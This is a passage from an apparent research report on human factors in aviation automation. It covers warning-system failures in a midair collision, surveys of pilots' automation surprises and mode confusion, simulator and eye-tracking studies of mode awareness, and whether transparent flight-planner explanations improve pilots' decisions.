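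Designers set these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. Originally, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limits.

The absence of a resolution advisory is some evidence at 3,000 feet that the crew does not need to maneuver, but it is no evidence at 450 feet, where the system suppresses these advisories. On this type of jet, the traffic display correctly shows "TA ONLY" when resolution advisories are unavailable. Yet many of the PSA pilots investigators interviewed did not know the height at which suppression begins.

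The crew did not discuss the advisory, and the NTSB could not determine how much the pilots knew about the helicopter. Both were busy with a demanding turn toward the runway. City lights behind the helicopter would have made it hard to see until about ten seconds before impact. The crew could also hear the controller ask the helicopter whether it had the jet in sight, which may have reassured them. They pulled up about one second before the collision.

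The controller's conflict alert began 26 seconds before impact. Three calculations can trigger it, some based on predicted paths and others on current positions, but the alert is the same for all of them, so it doesn't clearly indicate how serious the conflict is. The alert tone was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and warns that these may make controllers less responsive.

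The controller's behavior gives this explanation little support. He responded in about six seconds, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Wickens and colleagues had also found no sign that controllers responded more slowly at facilities with more false alerts. He asked whether the crew of the helicopter involved in the conflict could see the jet. An alert that conveyed the severity of the conflict, as the NTSB recommends, might have prompted a direct instruction sooner, but the investigation can't establish this.

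The helicopter's crew had told the controller almost two minutes before the collision that they could see the jet. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, among five airplanes approaching in the dark, and the NTSB thinks the instructor pilot probably answered from habit. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots briefly pressed the transmit button as he spoke, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor then asked the pilot to move left and guessed that the helicopter's position over the river was "why he's asking". The NTSB (2026) classed this as expectation bias.

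The NTSB simulated other warning systems in the same situation. A system that uses position broadcasts from other aircraft would have given the jet's crew spoken alerts with direction and distance 59 and 35 seconds before impact. A newer collision avoidance system, modified to issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet, reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. This result depends on pilots following the advisory promptly at very low altitude. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the altitude limits before requiring airlines to change their equipment.

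The airspace design had created the danger, and a better warning would have been the last defense against it. A helicopter flying at its maximum permitted height along the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to that runway. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision partly to failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

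### The 2013 review of flight path management

These accidents show how messages fail, but not how often. The largest attempt to look for patterns is the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, made up of specialists from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, unions and universities, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary reports from pilots and air traffic personnel. It also used data that trained observers collected on 9,155 ordinary flights.

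| Factor identified in the accident reports | Share of the 26 accidents |
|---|---|
| Error in flying by hand | Over 60% |
| Reliance on automation reduced awareness of the aircraft's situation | Over 50% |
| Pilots out of the control loop and not prepared to take over | Over 50% |
| Error in selecting a mode | 27% |
| Overconfidence in automation | About 25% |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% |

One accident can count toward several factors. The group took these judgments from the original investigations and did not reanalyze the evidence, so any hindsight bias in those reports carries over into the percentages. The sample is also small, and the 27% figure for mode selection errors represents only seven of 26 accidents. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 46%. It was not random, because the group chose accidents that involved flight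 path management.

How often malfunctions appear depends heavily on which flights are reviewed. They featured in 15% of the accidents and over half of the major incidents, and observers recorded them on 20% of ordinary flights. The figures for accidents and ordinary flights are not directly comparable, because observers count minor faults while accident reports name only those that contributed, so the difference does not show that malfunctions make accidents less likely. The major incidents include many serious failures that crews managed successfully, most of which a review limited to accidents would have left out.

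Mode confusion persisted even though manufacturers changed some displays and some airlines introduced mode callouts after a 1996 FAA review identified the problem. The working group examined more than 2,200 observers' accounts of crews that had used automation either very well or badly. The use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor or marginal ratings in the climb and in the descent and landing. Calling out and checking the modes correctly did not fully protect crews from confusion. Those who avoided it worked out beforehand what a selection would do, and briefed each other in more detail than procedures required.

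This finding fits the Asiana 214 crash, where reading HOLD aloud would not have helped a pilot who misunderstood how that mode affected speed. Several airlines told the group that they had put too much emphasis on calling out modes and too little on the aircraft's actual path.

### Hindsight and missing recoveries

Investigators know how the flight ended and which of its many signals turned out to matter. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) acknowledges that its understanding of events may differ substantially from that of people at the time. Its conclusions still describe the abnormal descent rate as "particularly obvious". The rate was obvious to someone examining the vertical path, but the pilots were looking at their position relative to the runway.

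Hindsight also makes it hard to tell whether people missed a message or noticed it and rejected it. The Tupolev's copilot repeated the TCAS command aloud, so he had noticed it. The Air France crew said nothing about the stall warning, so they may have missed it or noticed it and rejected it. The PARC/CAST group notes that investigators usually can't reconstruct intentions, decisions or the use of automation with much confidence.

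Accident investigations also tend to miss flights on which crews recovered. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the tail motor and continued to Jakarta. Their maintenance entry mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not learn what had happened. Investigators fully examined the recovery only because the next flight crashed.

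On December 4, 1991, seven weeks before the accident, the Air Inter captain was flying an A320 when it unexpectedly began to descend at 5,000 feet a minute as it approached its selected altitude. He overrode the autopilot and leveled off. The airline and Airbus investigated and found no definite explanation. The commission examined this event as part of the captain's history, but investigators have no comparable record for most pilots.

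Without knowing how often crews recover from a confusing message, nobody can calculate how likely one is to cause an accident. The seven accidents with mode selection errors could have come from seventy such errors or seventy thousand. Counting close calls only partly solves this. Position data from near Washington show 348 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which an airplane came within 500 feet of a helicopter on one of two routes. The data don't show whether the pilots knew they were close or what they expected their warning systems to do.

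## What pilots report in surveys

Researchers who want to know how often crews recover from a confusing mode change have to ask pilots. Surveys give a rough estimate and some insight into pilots' mental models, but the answers depend on what pilots remember and who volunteers.

### How often automation surprises pilots

De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, meaning a position, speed or configuration that reduces the margin of safety. Only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

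The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one in every 110 flights. An airline with 3,000 such pilots would have about 9,000 surprises a year and up to 900 undesired states, or about half as many if both pilots in a cockpit remember the same event. Airline accidents are so rare that crews must be recovering from almost all of these events.

Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, used similar questions and received 145 responses. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 mode confusions in their last year of operations, and 33% reported none. The average is approximate because pilots chose from bands such as "1–3" and "4–6". Counting each answer as the middle of its band, and "more than 20" as 20, gives the same average. The one pilot who chose "more than 20" had also said that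 confusion was rare. Without that answer, the average falls to 1.9.

In a third survey, mainly about a recovery technique, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025, *Recovery from startle and surprise*) also asked 239 pilots at a European airline whether they had ever been startled or surprised in flight.

| Survey | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Boer and Hurts | Automation surprise | One year | About 3 per pilot |
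| Albano and colleagues | Mode confusion | One year | About 2 per pilot |
| Vlaskamp and colleagues | Any startle or surprise, including a lightning strike | Whole career | 91% of pilots at least once |

Some of the differences between the surveys come from their definitions. The Dutch survey asked about the last time a pilot had said something like "What is it doing now?" Mode confusion is narrower, because the pilot must believe that the automation is in one mode when it is in another. One Dutch pilot described how an aircraft already on an approach can turn back toward the start if someone enters a new approach in the FMS. The pilot knew the reason but was still surprised for a fraction of a second, so this was an automation surprise without mode confusion. If pilots typically have three surprises a year, the 9% in the third survey who said they had never been startled or surprised can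 hardly have been using the Dutch definition.

Definitions probably explain only part of the difference, since the surveys also covered different pilots, aircraft and years. The Brazilian survey ran in June 2021, after the pandemic had cut flying, and pilots who fly less have fewer chances to be confused.

About 61% of the Brazilian answers on where confusion had occurred named one of three modes within vertical navigation (VNAV), in which the FMS controls the descent path and speed. Most respondents flew the Boeing 737, so this result may not hold for other aircraft. Albano and colleagues describe a typical case. During a descent, the path mode (VNAV PTH) follows a calculated slope. In an unexpected tailwind, the aircraft first speeds up to stay on the slope. If it would still end up more than 150 feet too high, the system switches without pilot input to the speed mode (VNAV SPD), which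 controls airspeed instead of following the slope. The aircraft may then miss an altitude limit. The FMS screen shows DRAG REQUIRED, which indicates a remedy but not why the mode changed.

In both surveys, less experienced pilots reported more of these events. In Brazil, 53% of pilots with more than 12,000 hours reported no confusion in the past year, compared with 12% of those with fewer than 4,000. De Boer and Hurts also linked surprises to more complex modes and to duty periods longer than eight hours.

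### Who answers, and what they remember

Nobody knows whether these rates are too high or too low overall. Small surprises are easy to forget, which would lower the rates, but pilots may also count an event from 14 months ago as part of the past year, which would raise them.

Relying on volunteers can also bias a survey. A 2013 post on a pilots' forum, *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'*, appears to be an invitation to the Dutch survey. It gave automation surprise as the subject, so pilots who had experienced it had more reason to respond. Suppose half of all pilots have one surprise a year and half have four, for a true average of 2.5. If the second group is twice as likely to respond, the survey average will be 3.

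Low participation makes this more likely. The 239 pilots in the survey by Vlaskamp and colleagues were about 7% of the airline's pilots. A survey of automation monitoring published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) covered 4.5% of the pilots at one airline, and more than half of its respondents had flown their aircraft type for over four years. Such a sample provides little information about pilots who are new to an aircraft.

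The US National Academies criticized a survey that selected pilots qualified for airline operations but also counted events from their other flying. The resulting event rate mixed different kinds of operation, so it could not be used as a rate for airlines.

The Dutch estimate is therefore good evidence that surprises are a normal part of airline flying, but it only weakly supports a figure of three rather than one or six.

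### Whether pilots can explain what happened

In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' mental models directly. They wrote descriptions of five events in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and gave three to each of 202 airline pilots. They asked each pilot for as many explanations as the pilot could think of. They discarded 24 questionnaires as unclear or incomplete and analyzed the other 178.

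The researchers accepted any explanation that gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how that cause produced the behavior. They did not accept a suggested fix on its own.

| Event | Pilots | All explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Localizer interception:** the aircraft overshoots the radio beam that marks the runway centerline | 89 | 83% | 9% |
| **Altitude capture:** the aircraft climbs past a newly selected altitude | 89 | 49% | 42% |
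| **Turn after takeoff:** the aircraft ignores a new heading | 178 | 48% | 32% |
| **Runway change:** the aircraft does not join the new approach | 89 | 29% | 58% |
| **Vertical navigation:** the aircraft misses altitude limits in a correctly programmed descent | 89 | 21% | 61% |

The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations.

Most pilots could explain the overshoot, probably because they would face the same difficulty when flying by hand. An aircraft that meets the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle can't turn quickly enough to stay on it. The turn after takeoff has no parallel in hand flying. The autopilot will not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height, which the displays in most aircraft do not show.

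The two hardest events depend on data inside the FMS. A change of runway can leave a gap in the stored route, and the FMS may then hold the last heading. The gap does not arise if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, so the same action works on only some flights. In the vertical navigation event, the outcome depends on a calculation the pilot can't see, which uses the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and energy.

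Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation becomes more complex. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but they did not measure complexity separately, and five events are too few to rule out other explanations.

Neither rank nor flight hours was related to how well pilots explained the events, although the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. The source of a pilot's automation training made no difference either. Captains nevertheless rated the FMS as easier to understand than first officers did. Pilots who considered the FMS predictable gave better explanations, perhaps because understanding a system makes it seem more predictable.

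Experienced pilots report fewer surprises from the automation than less experienced pilots do, but explain them no better. Flying may teach pilots what the automation will do in familiar situations without teaching them why, which would explain both results. For example, a captain who has seen a runway change fail may always check the heading afterwards without ever learning about the gap in the route.

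Pilots took the test from memory, without displays to look at, and some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. The researchers scored blank answers as wrong, so a lack of effort would look like a lack of knowledge. In a real cockpit, pilots could inspect the annunciator but would have much less time. The differences between events are therefore more informative than the percentages.

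### An altitude the aircraft never captures

The altitude-capture event shows how a small gap in a pilot's mental model can cause a large surprise. The altitudes here are invented, but the sequence of events comes from the questionnaire.

1. A controller clears an aircraft to climb to 12,000 feet. The pilot sets 12,000 in the altitude window and the climb begins.
2. At 11,300 feet, the automation changes from its climb mode to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off. The letters ACQ, for "acquire", flash on the annunciator.
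3. The controller now tells the pilot to stop at 11,000 feet, which the aircraft has already passed.
4. The pilot sets 11,000 in the window.
5. The aircraft keeps climbing, and does not level off at 11,000 or at 12,000.

Mauro and colleagues explain that once the automation is in altitude capture, it does not respond to a new altitude setting, even if the pilot has entered the right number and the window displays it. The pilot does not choose when this mode begins. It begins at a height that depends on the aircraft's energy, so the height varies from flight to flight. A pilot who has often changed the altitude setting late in a climb, but before the capture began, could easily conclude that the autopilot always follows the altitude in the window.

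This explains why the autopilot ignores 11,000 feet, but not fully why the aircraft also climbs through 12,000. The capture probably ends because its original target is no longer set, and the automation then enters a mode that continues the climb. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes one such mode on the MD-80 airliner. Unlike the flight level change mode, the MD-80's vertical speed mode does not level off at the selected altitude, because the designers intended it only to hold a rate of climb or descent. Even a mode that levels off would not help here, since an aircraft climbing from 11,300 feet is moving away from 11,000.

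To descend to 11,000 feet, the pilot has to select a descent or disconnect the autopilot and lower the nose. A pilot flying by hand would have lowered the nose as soon as the controller called. With the autopilot engaged, changing the selected altitude feels like the same action. About four in ten of the pilots given this event could not give any acceptable reason why the change failed to start a descent. In an incident report reproduced by MITRE, a US research organization, a pilot complained of "just too many different functions" that could control altitude capture.

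### Overtrust or a mistaken understanding

The pilot in this example might be surprised because they trusted the autopilot to level off and stopped watching it, or because they watched it closely but misunderstood how it works. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used answers from the Dutch survey to compare two models that roughly correspond to these explanations.

The first is an individual-error model that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010. In de Boer and Dekker's summary, people trust automation too much, pay less attention to it and lose track of the situation. The longer nothing contradicts them, the more complacent they can become. The second is a sensemaking model, in which people fit what they see into their current understanding and revise it only when the mismatch is too large to ignore. The first model suggests making pilots more resistant to complacency,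 while the second suggests preparing them for ambiguous situations and making the automation easier to understand.

De Boer and Dekker identified three points on which the models seem to disagree.

| Question | Individual error predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall afterwards? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a large fall |
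| Who noticed the problem? | A colleague or an alert | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alert, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% system malfunction, 21% too much trust, 19% lack of system knowledge, 14% poor awareness |

They concluded that all three results favored sensemaking. For the first two, they used a chi-squared test to compare the answers with an even spread across the options. The question about trust had 180 answers and six options, so an even spread would put 30 pilots in each. Instead, 106 chose "did not change", and the test statistic was 252, far too large to be due to chance.

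But neither model predicts an even spread of answers. The test ignores which answer is most popular, so it would also have produced 252 if those 106 pilots had reported "much less trust", the answer that best fits the individual-error model. The test shows that the pilots preferred some answers to others, but any support for sensemaking has to come from which answers they preferred.

The pilots' answers about trust are evidence against the idea that a single surprise usually does serious damage. They are weaker evidence against the individual-error model as de Boer and Dekker state it, since de Boer and Dekker claim only that one contradiction *may* reduce trust considerably. Pilots who have several surprises a year may also have adjusted their trust long ago.

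The result on who noticed each surprise is weaker, because the survey asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed at what the automation was doing. That question favors events they noticed themselves and can't include surprises that nobody noticed. MITRE makes the same point about incident reports, since people can't easily describe something they were unaware of.

The result on causes depends mostly on how one interprets reports of "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker treat these as a sign that pilots misunderstood a working system, because certified aircraft systems are very reliable. This is plausible for many of the reports, but the survey did not check any of them. The 2013 review of flight path management found that observers recorded malfunctions on 20% of ordinary flights, so some of the reported malfunctions were probably real.

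Without that interpretation, the figures for the two models are similar. De Boer and Dekker give 12% as the figure for too much trust, which is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave. They report malfunctions as a share of the 180 surprises, and on that basis the figure for too much trust is 21%. This is close to the 19% for lack of system knowledge, if that figure is also a share of surprises.

In the Brazilian survey, too, most pilots (81%) had noticed the problem themselves. But the most common causes were different: lack of situational or mode awareness tied with high workload at 41 mentions each, while lack of knowledge about modes had 30. Pilots may have cited awareness more often because the questionnaire was about mode confusion.

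De Boer and Dekker also argue that terms such as "complacency" have no explanatory power and only blame the operator. Their data can't support a conclusion that strong, and complacency and misunderstanding can both explain the same event. The pilot of Asiana 214, for example, relied too much on the autothrottle because he misunderstood the mode it was in. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what pilots were looking at before the surprise. Eye-tracking experiments can record this, unlike questionnaires.

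### What pilots say they trust

Pilots sometimes get conflicting information from two sources. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots described such conflicts about weather, traffic and navigation. Weather conflicts were the most common, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on a tablet.

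Most pilots said they trusted the certified system, citing its accuracy, its reliability, how recent its data were and what they knew about the source. Most also acted on it, partly because they trusted it, but also because their training and the rules required them to use it and because it showed the more hazardous situation. The last reason makes sense even for a pilot who doubts the system, since an unnecessary detour usually does little harm.

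Attitudes toward future automation are even harder to connect with behavior. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) reports a survey of 125 current, former and trainee pilots about two proposals for airliners. The first would leave one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise while the other rested. The second would put only one pilot on the aircraft for the whole flight. Both would depend on more capable automation and possibly on help from the ground.

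About 81% of respondents rejected reduced crews. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 2.12 for one pilot during cruise and 1.59 for one pilot throughout the flight. In their written answers, respondents worried about emergencies, workload, fatigue and having no second person to check their actions. Those who could accept a single pilot in cruise wanted reliable automation whose behavior they could understand.

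Respondents who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews, but the correlation was only 0.32, so trust was associated with about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Older respondents were slightly less accepting, while flight experience made no significant difference. Fear of losing work had no significant effect either, but the questions measuring it were not very consistent with one another, so the survey is weak evidence that job security plays no part.

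These answers don't show how the same people would behave with such a system in front of them. Research that de Boer and Dekker cite found no strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how poorly they monitor it. For collision avoidance, researchers can compare what pilots say about ignoring TCAS commands with records of what aircraft did, but no airline has yet produced comparable records for a single-pilot airliner. Most of the working pilots who rejected the idea presumably let an autopilot fly for much of every trip, so their answers may reflect concern about losing the other pilot more than distrust of automation.

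## Flight deck experiments on modes, displays and explanations

Surveys miss surprises that pilots never noticed. In a simulator, researchers can create a surprise, so they know which mode was active, what the pilot should have done and, with an eye tracker, whether the pilot looked at the annunciator.

### What pilots know about unusual situations

In Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers included events that earlier work suggested would cause trouble, and asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight.

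Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots as a group did much worse in situations that rarely occur in service and on questions about how the modes work.

| Task | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 named both |
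| Say at what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew |
| Leave the approach mode once it is following the radio beams | 3 knew all three methods, 7 knew none |
| Explain how the automation holds speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 knew |

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft drives the thrust levers toward takeoff power. A pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not disconnect it. Three of them remembered this step when the researchers asked about it directly, so they had the knowledge but did not apply it.

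The pilots gave these answers in words, before the takeoff began. Pilots actually abandoning a takeoff might feel the levers move under their hands, and two of those questioned said they would hold the levers back just in case. The answers are therefore good evidence of what the pilots did not know, but not of how many would have failed to stop.

On the final approach, the researchers cut off the glide path signal at about 3,000 feet. The glide path indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the main display, and the only warning flag was on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to realize what had happened, although they were looking directly at the display. At a typical descent rate, an aircraft at 3,000 feet lands in about four minutes.

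Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and forgot to engage a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three of the planted tasks. One comment after the flight was "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can use a few familiar methods for years without finding the gaps in their mental models, which may explain why the captains in the survey by Mauro and colleagues were confident.

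Sarter and Woods (2000) later ran a full-mission simulation of the more automated Airbus A320, described in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all.

### Looking without noticing

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) investigated whether pilots miss modes because they don't look at them. They tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the set-up before the team had analyzed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines followed real checklists and procedures while an experimenter acted as the second pilot.

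*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a review for the FAA, reports that the pilots looked at the annunciator only 2.5% of the time. The average glance lasted just 0.4 seconds, so they may still have checked it often. If the 2.5% figure applies to the whole hour, it allows for about 225 glances, or one every 16 seconds. The pilots spent far more time looking at speed, altitude and attitude, which show what the aircraft is doing in any mode.

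Three times, the researchers made the annunciator display a mode that did not belong in that part of the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display, but only one pilot noticed that the mode was wrong, and only once. The aircraft kept flying correctly, so pilots who judged the automation by the aircraft's behavior had no reason to suspect an error.

Another event did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the automation switched to a mode called VNAV ALT, in which the aircraft stays level and does not begin its planned descent. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report what the pilots did:

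- Four made sure that the correct mode was active before the descent point.
- Nine looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing.
- Seven neither corrected the mode nor, apparently, looked at the label.

With only 20 pilots, the true share who would correct the mode could plausibly be between 8% and 42%. The difference between the other two groups still matters for design, because a brighter label might have helped the seven who did not look, but the nine who looked needed to know that VNAV ALT meant the aircraft would not descend. Many of the pilots who missed the descent could not understand why it had not started.

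Eye tracking can't fully explain those nine cases. Mumaw and Billman note that the pilots may not have registered which VNAV mode was showing, or may have registered it without understanding its effect. People can also look at a display while thinking about something else or listening to the radio.

Two pilots should notice more mode changes than one pilot would. Björklund and colleagues (2006), whose work Sarter summarizes, recorded 418 mode changes on 12 simulated Boeing 737 flights. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator after 56% of the changes and the other pilot after 65%. The overall figure of about 40% unchecked matches the average of the two pilots' miss rates, so it seems to count each pilot separately. If the pilots looked independently, both would miss about 15% of changes. If they tended to miss the same changes, both could miss as many as 35%.

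The two pilots in a crew are likely to overlap somewhat in what they fail to monitor. Jarvis (2017) tracked 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that when the autopilot was flying, both pilots moved their attention from the attitude display to the navigation display, so both were neglecting the attitude display.

Pilots who rely on the aircraft's behavior also have to notice when it goes wrong. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), airline pilots flew approaches using a mode that controls the angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter instead engaged the mode that controls the rate of descent. Investigators suspected the same kind of mix-up between modes at Strasbourg. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the steep descent until the aircraft was well off the glide path.

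### Lights, vibrations and sounds

One remedy is to announce mode changes in a way that pilots can notice without looking at the annunciator. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested a small device that vibrates against the wrist. They had 21 flight instructors fly a desktop simulator in three groups. One group received alerts to automatic mode changes from the usual display, one from vibration and one from both. The display-only group noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them, according to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). In one case, the pilots with the device responded in about two seconds instead of five. For most other events, they were about one second faster.

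Nikolic and Sarter (2000) tested two visual signals that pilots could notice from the corner of the eye, a more conspicuous annunciator and a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. Sarter compares the results of the two experiments in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*. Both visual signals improved detection over the standard annunciator, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes. Vibration had its largest advantage when pilots were busy managing the automation. None of the signals made the pilots worse at flying or at noticing other traffic.

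The signals could also show which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. Pilots misidentified only one of 576 changes when the signals used color, and seven of 168, or about 4%, when they used vibration on the inner or outer wrist. Such a signal tells a pilot much less than a warning that the aircraft will not start its descent.

Pilots can miss a vibration, light or sound when something else competes with it. They sometimes missed a vibration on an arm that was moving a control, and a follow-up experiment found that lights were harder to notice against a changing background of similar colors, as on most modern cockpit displays. Neither of the two main experiments included sound, which competes with the radio and the other pilot's voice. Sarter cites Latorella (1999), who found that people were slower to acknowledge an interruption during a listening task than during a visual one. Even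 a loud spoken warning can fail. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down for as long as ten seconds while a voice repeated "terrain, terrain."

The high detection rates also depend on what pilots expect. In both experiments, one of the pilots' tasks was to detect mode changes. They caught 83% of them with the ordinary display, while in the 747 study at most one of the 20 pilots noticed each planted false label. The studies used different pilots, simulators and mode changes, but much of the gap is probably because the 747 pilots had no reason to expect a false label.

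Another experiment in Sarter's review shows how strongly a warning can redirect pilots' attention. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2012) paused a simulated A320 flight and told the 12 pilots that a malfunction would follow. The pilots had been looking mostly at the navigation and main flight displays, but after the pause they looked mostly at the aircraft systems display, where they could find the fault, a fuel leak. Pilots on an ordinary flight get no such warning, so experiments that give one are likely to overestimate how quickly crews find faults.

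Pilots would also have to keep noticing a vibrating device over years of service. Björklund and colleagues counted 171 automatic mode changes on their 12 flights, or about 14 on each hour-long trip. A device that announced all of them would vibrate about every four minutes, nearly always for something routine. Pilots might learn to ignore it, and a single simulator session can't show whether they would.

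### Displays that show what the aircraft will do

A pilot who notices VNAV ALT still has to work out what it means. NASA researchers tried to remove this step with an annunciator that showed the aircraft's behavior and its target instead of the control modes. Airline pilots performed better in a simulator after training in the logic of vertical guidance, and better still with the same training and the new display. Since both groups had the training, the additional gain is evidence that the display itself helped. Such a display could help pilots like the nine who looked at the label and did nothing, whereas a vibration would mainly help those who did not look.

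Showing pilots a target also carries a risk, because the target may no longer be the right one. For example, the flight director can guide pilots toward a landing they should abandon. Reynal and colleagues (2017), also in Sarter's review, put ten airline pilots into an approach that was too unstable to continue safely. The five who continued spent longer looking at the attitude display, which shows the flight director's guidance, while the five who broke off the approach looked more at the navigation display before deciding.

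With five pilots in each group, this is only suggestive. The guidance may have held the pilots' attention and kept them from noticing that the approach was unstable, or pilots who had already decided to land may have looked at what they needed for landing. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the guidance and keep the approach the same.

### Three levels of transparency

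A mode label covers only a small part of what a pilot might want to know. Chen, Procci, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, divided the rest into levels. Their model, developed for the US Army, builds on a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, understands it and predicts what will happen next. The automation should support each step:

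1. **What it is doing**, including its goal, its current action and its plan.
2. **Why it is doing it**, including the reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
3. **What it expects to happen**, including how uncertain the prediction is and how the plan could fail.

In an invented example, a planner recommends a diversion to another airport. At level 1, it shows the airport, runway and route. At level 2, it adds that the crosswind at the nearest airport is too strong for the aircraft. At level 3, it predicts a landing with 40 minutes of fuel remaining and shows that a forecast thunderstorm could close the runway before the aircraft lands.

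Level 2 comes closest to what this report calls explainability. But the VNAV ALT event suggests that pilots sometimes need a prediction more than an explanation. The label showed the current mode, which is level 1 information. A level 3 message that the aircraft would remain at its cruise altitude past the descent point would have given them a reason to act, even if they didn't know why the mode had changed.

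Level 3 also addresses a problem with ordinary warnings, which are either on or off. Sarter describes "likelihood" alarms, which indicate whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. Under high workload, these are more helpful than ordinary alarms for deciding whether to interrupt another task. But a probability is useful only if it is accurate. A planner that displays 90% for plans that succeed 70% of the time would encourage overtrust.

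### Do explanations help pilots reject bad advice?

NASA tested explanations with a planner intended for flights with fewer pilots on board. If an aircraft could not land at its destination, the planner recommended another airport to a specialist on the ground. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, Sadler, Battiste, Ho and colleagues (2016) had 12 airline-qualified pilots play that specialist. The pilots had to find airports for several aircraft under time pressure. They always saw the recommendation and basic facts about weather, aircraft and runways. In some scenarios they also saw a risk rating, and in others they saw both the rating and the reasons for it.

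When given more information, the pilots said they trusted the planner more, and they agreed with it more often. They were also less likely to verify its recommendation or explore other airports, though they sensibly checked more when the risk was high. In *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler, Koltai and colleagues, 2017), 13 commercial pilots used a related planner for emergency landings. Their stated trust was highest when the planner gave its reasons, rather than only a number for the chance of success.

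Neither result shows that the pilots made better choices. In the experiment by Sadler and colleagues, the planner recommended the best available airport even when every option was risky, so agreeing with it more often was correct. The same drop in checking would have been dangerous if the planner had used an outdated weather report.

Invented numbers show why agreement is a poor substitute for correct choice. Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right.

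| Invented example | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, of 90 | 75 | 87 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Total agreement | 79 | 95 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 89 |

With explanations, the pilots agree with the system more often and make more correct decisions, but they also accept twice as many bad recommendations. They reject 12 fewer good recommendations and accept four more bad ones. The explanations therefore do net harm if accepting one bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting three good ones, which is easy to imagine when pilots are choosing where to land in an emergency.

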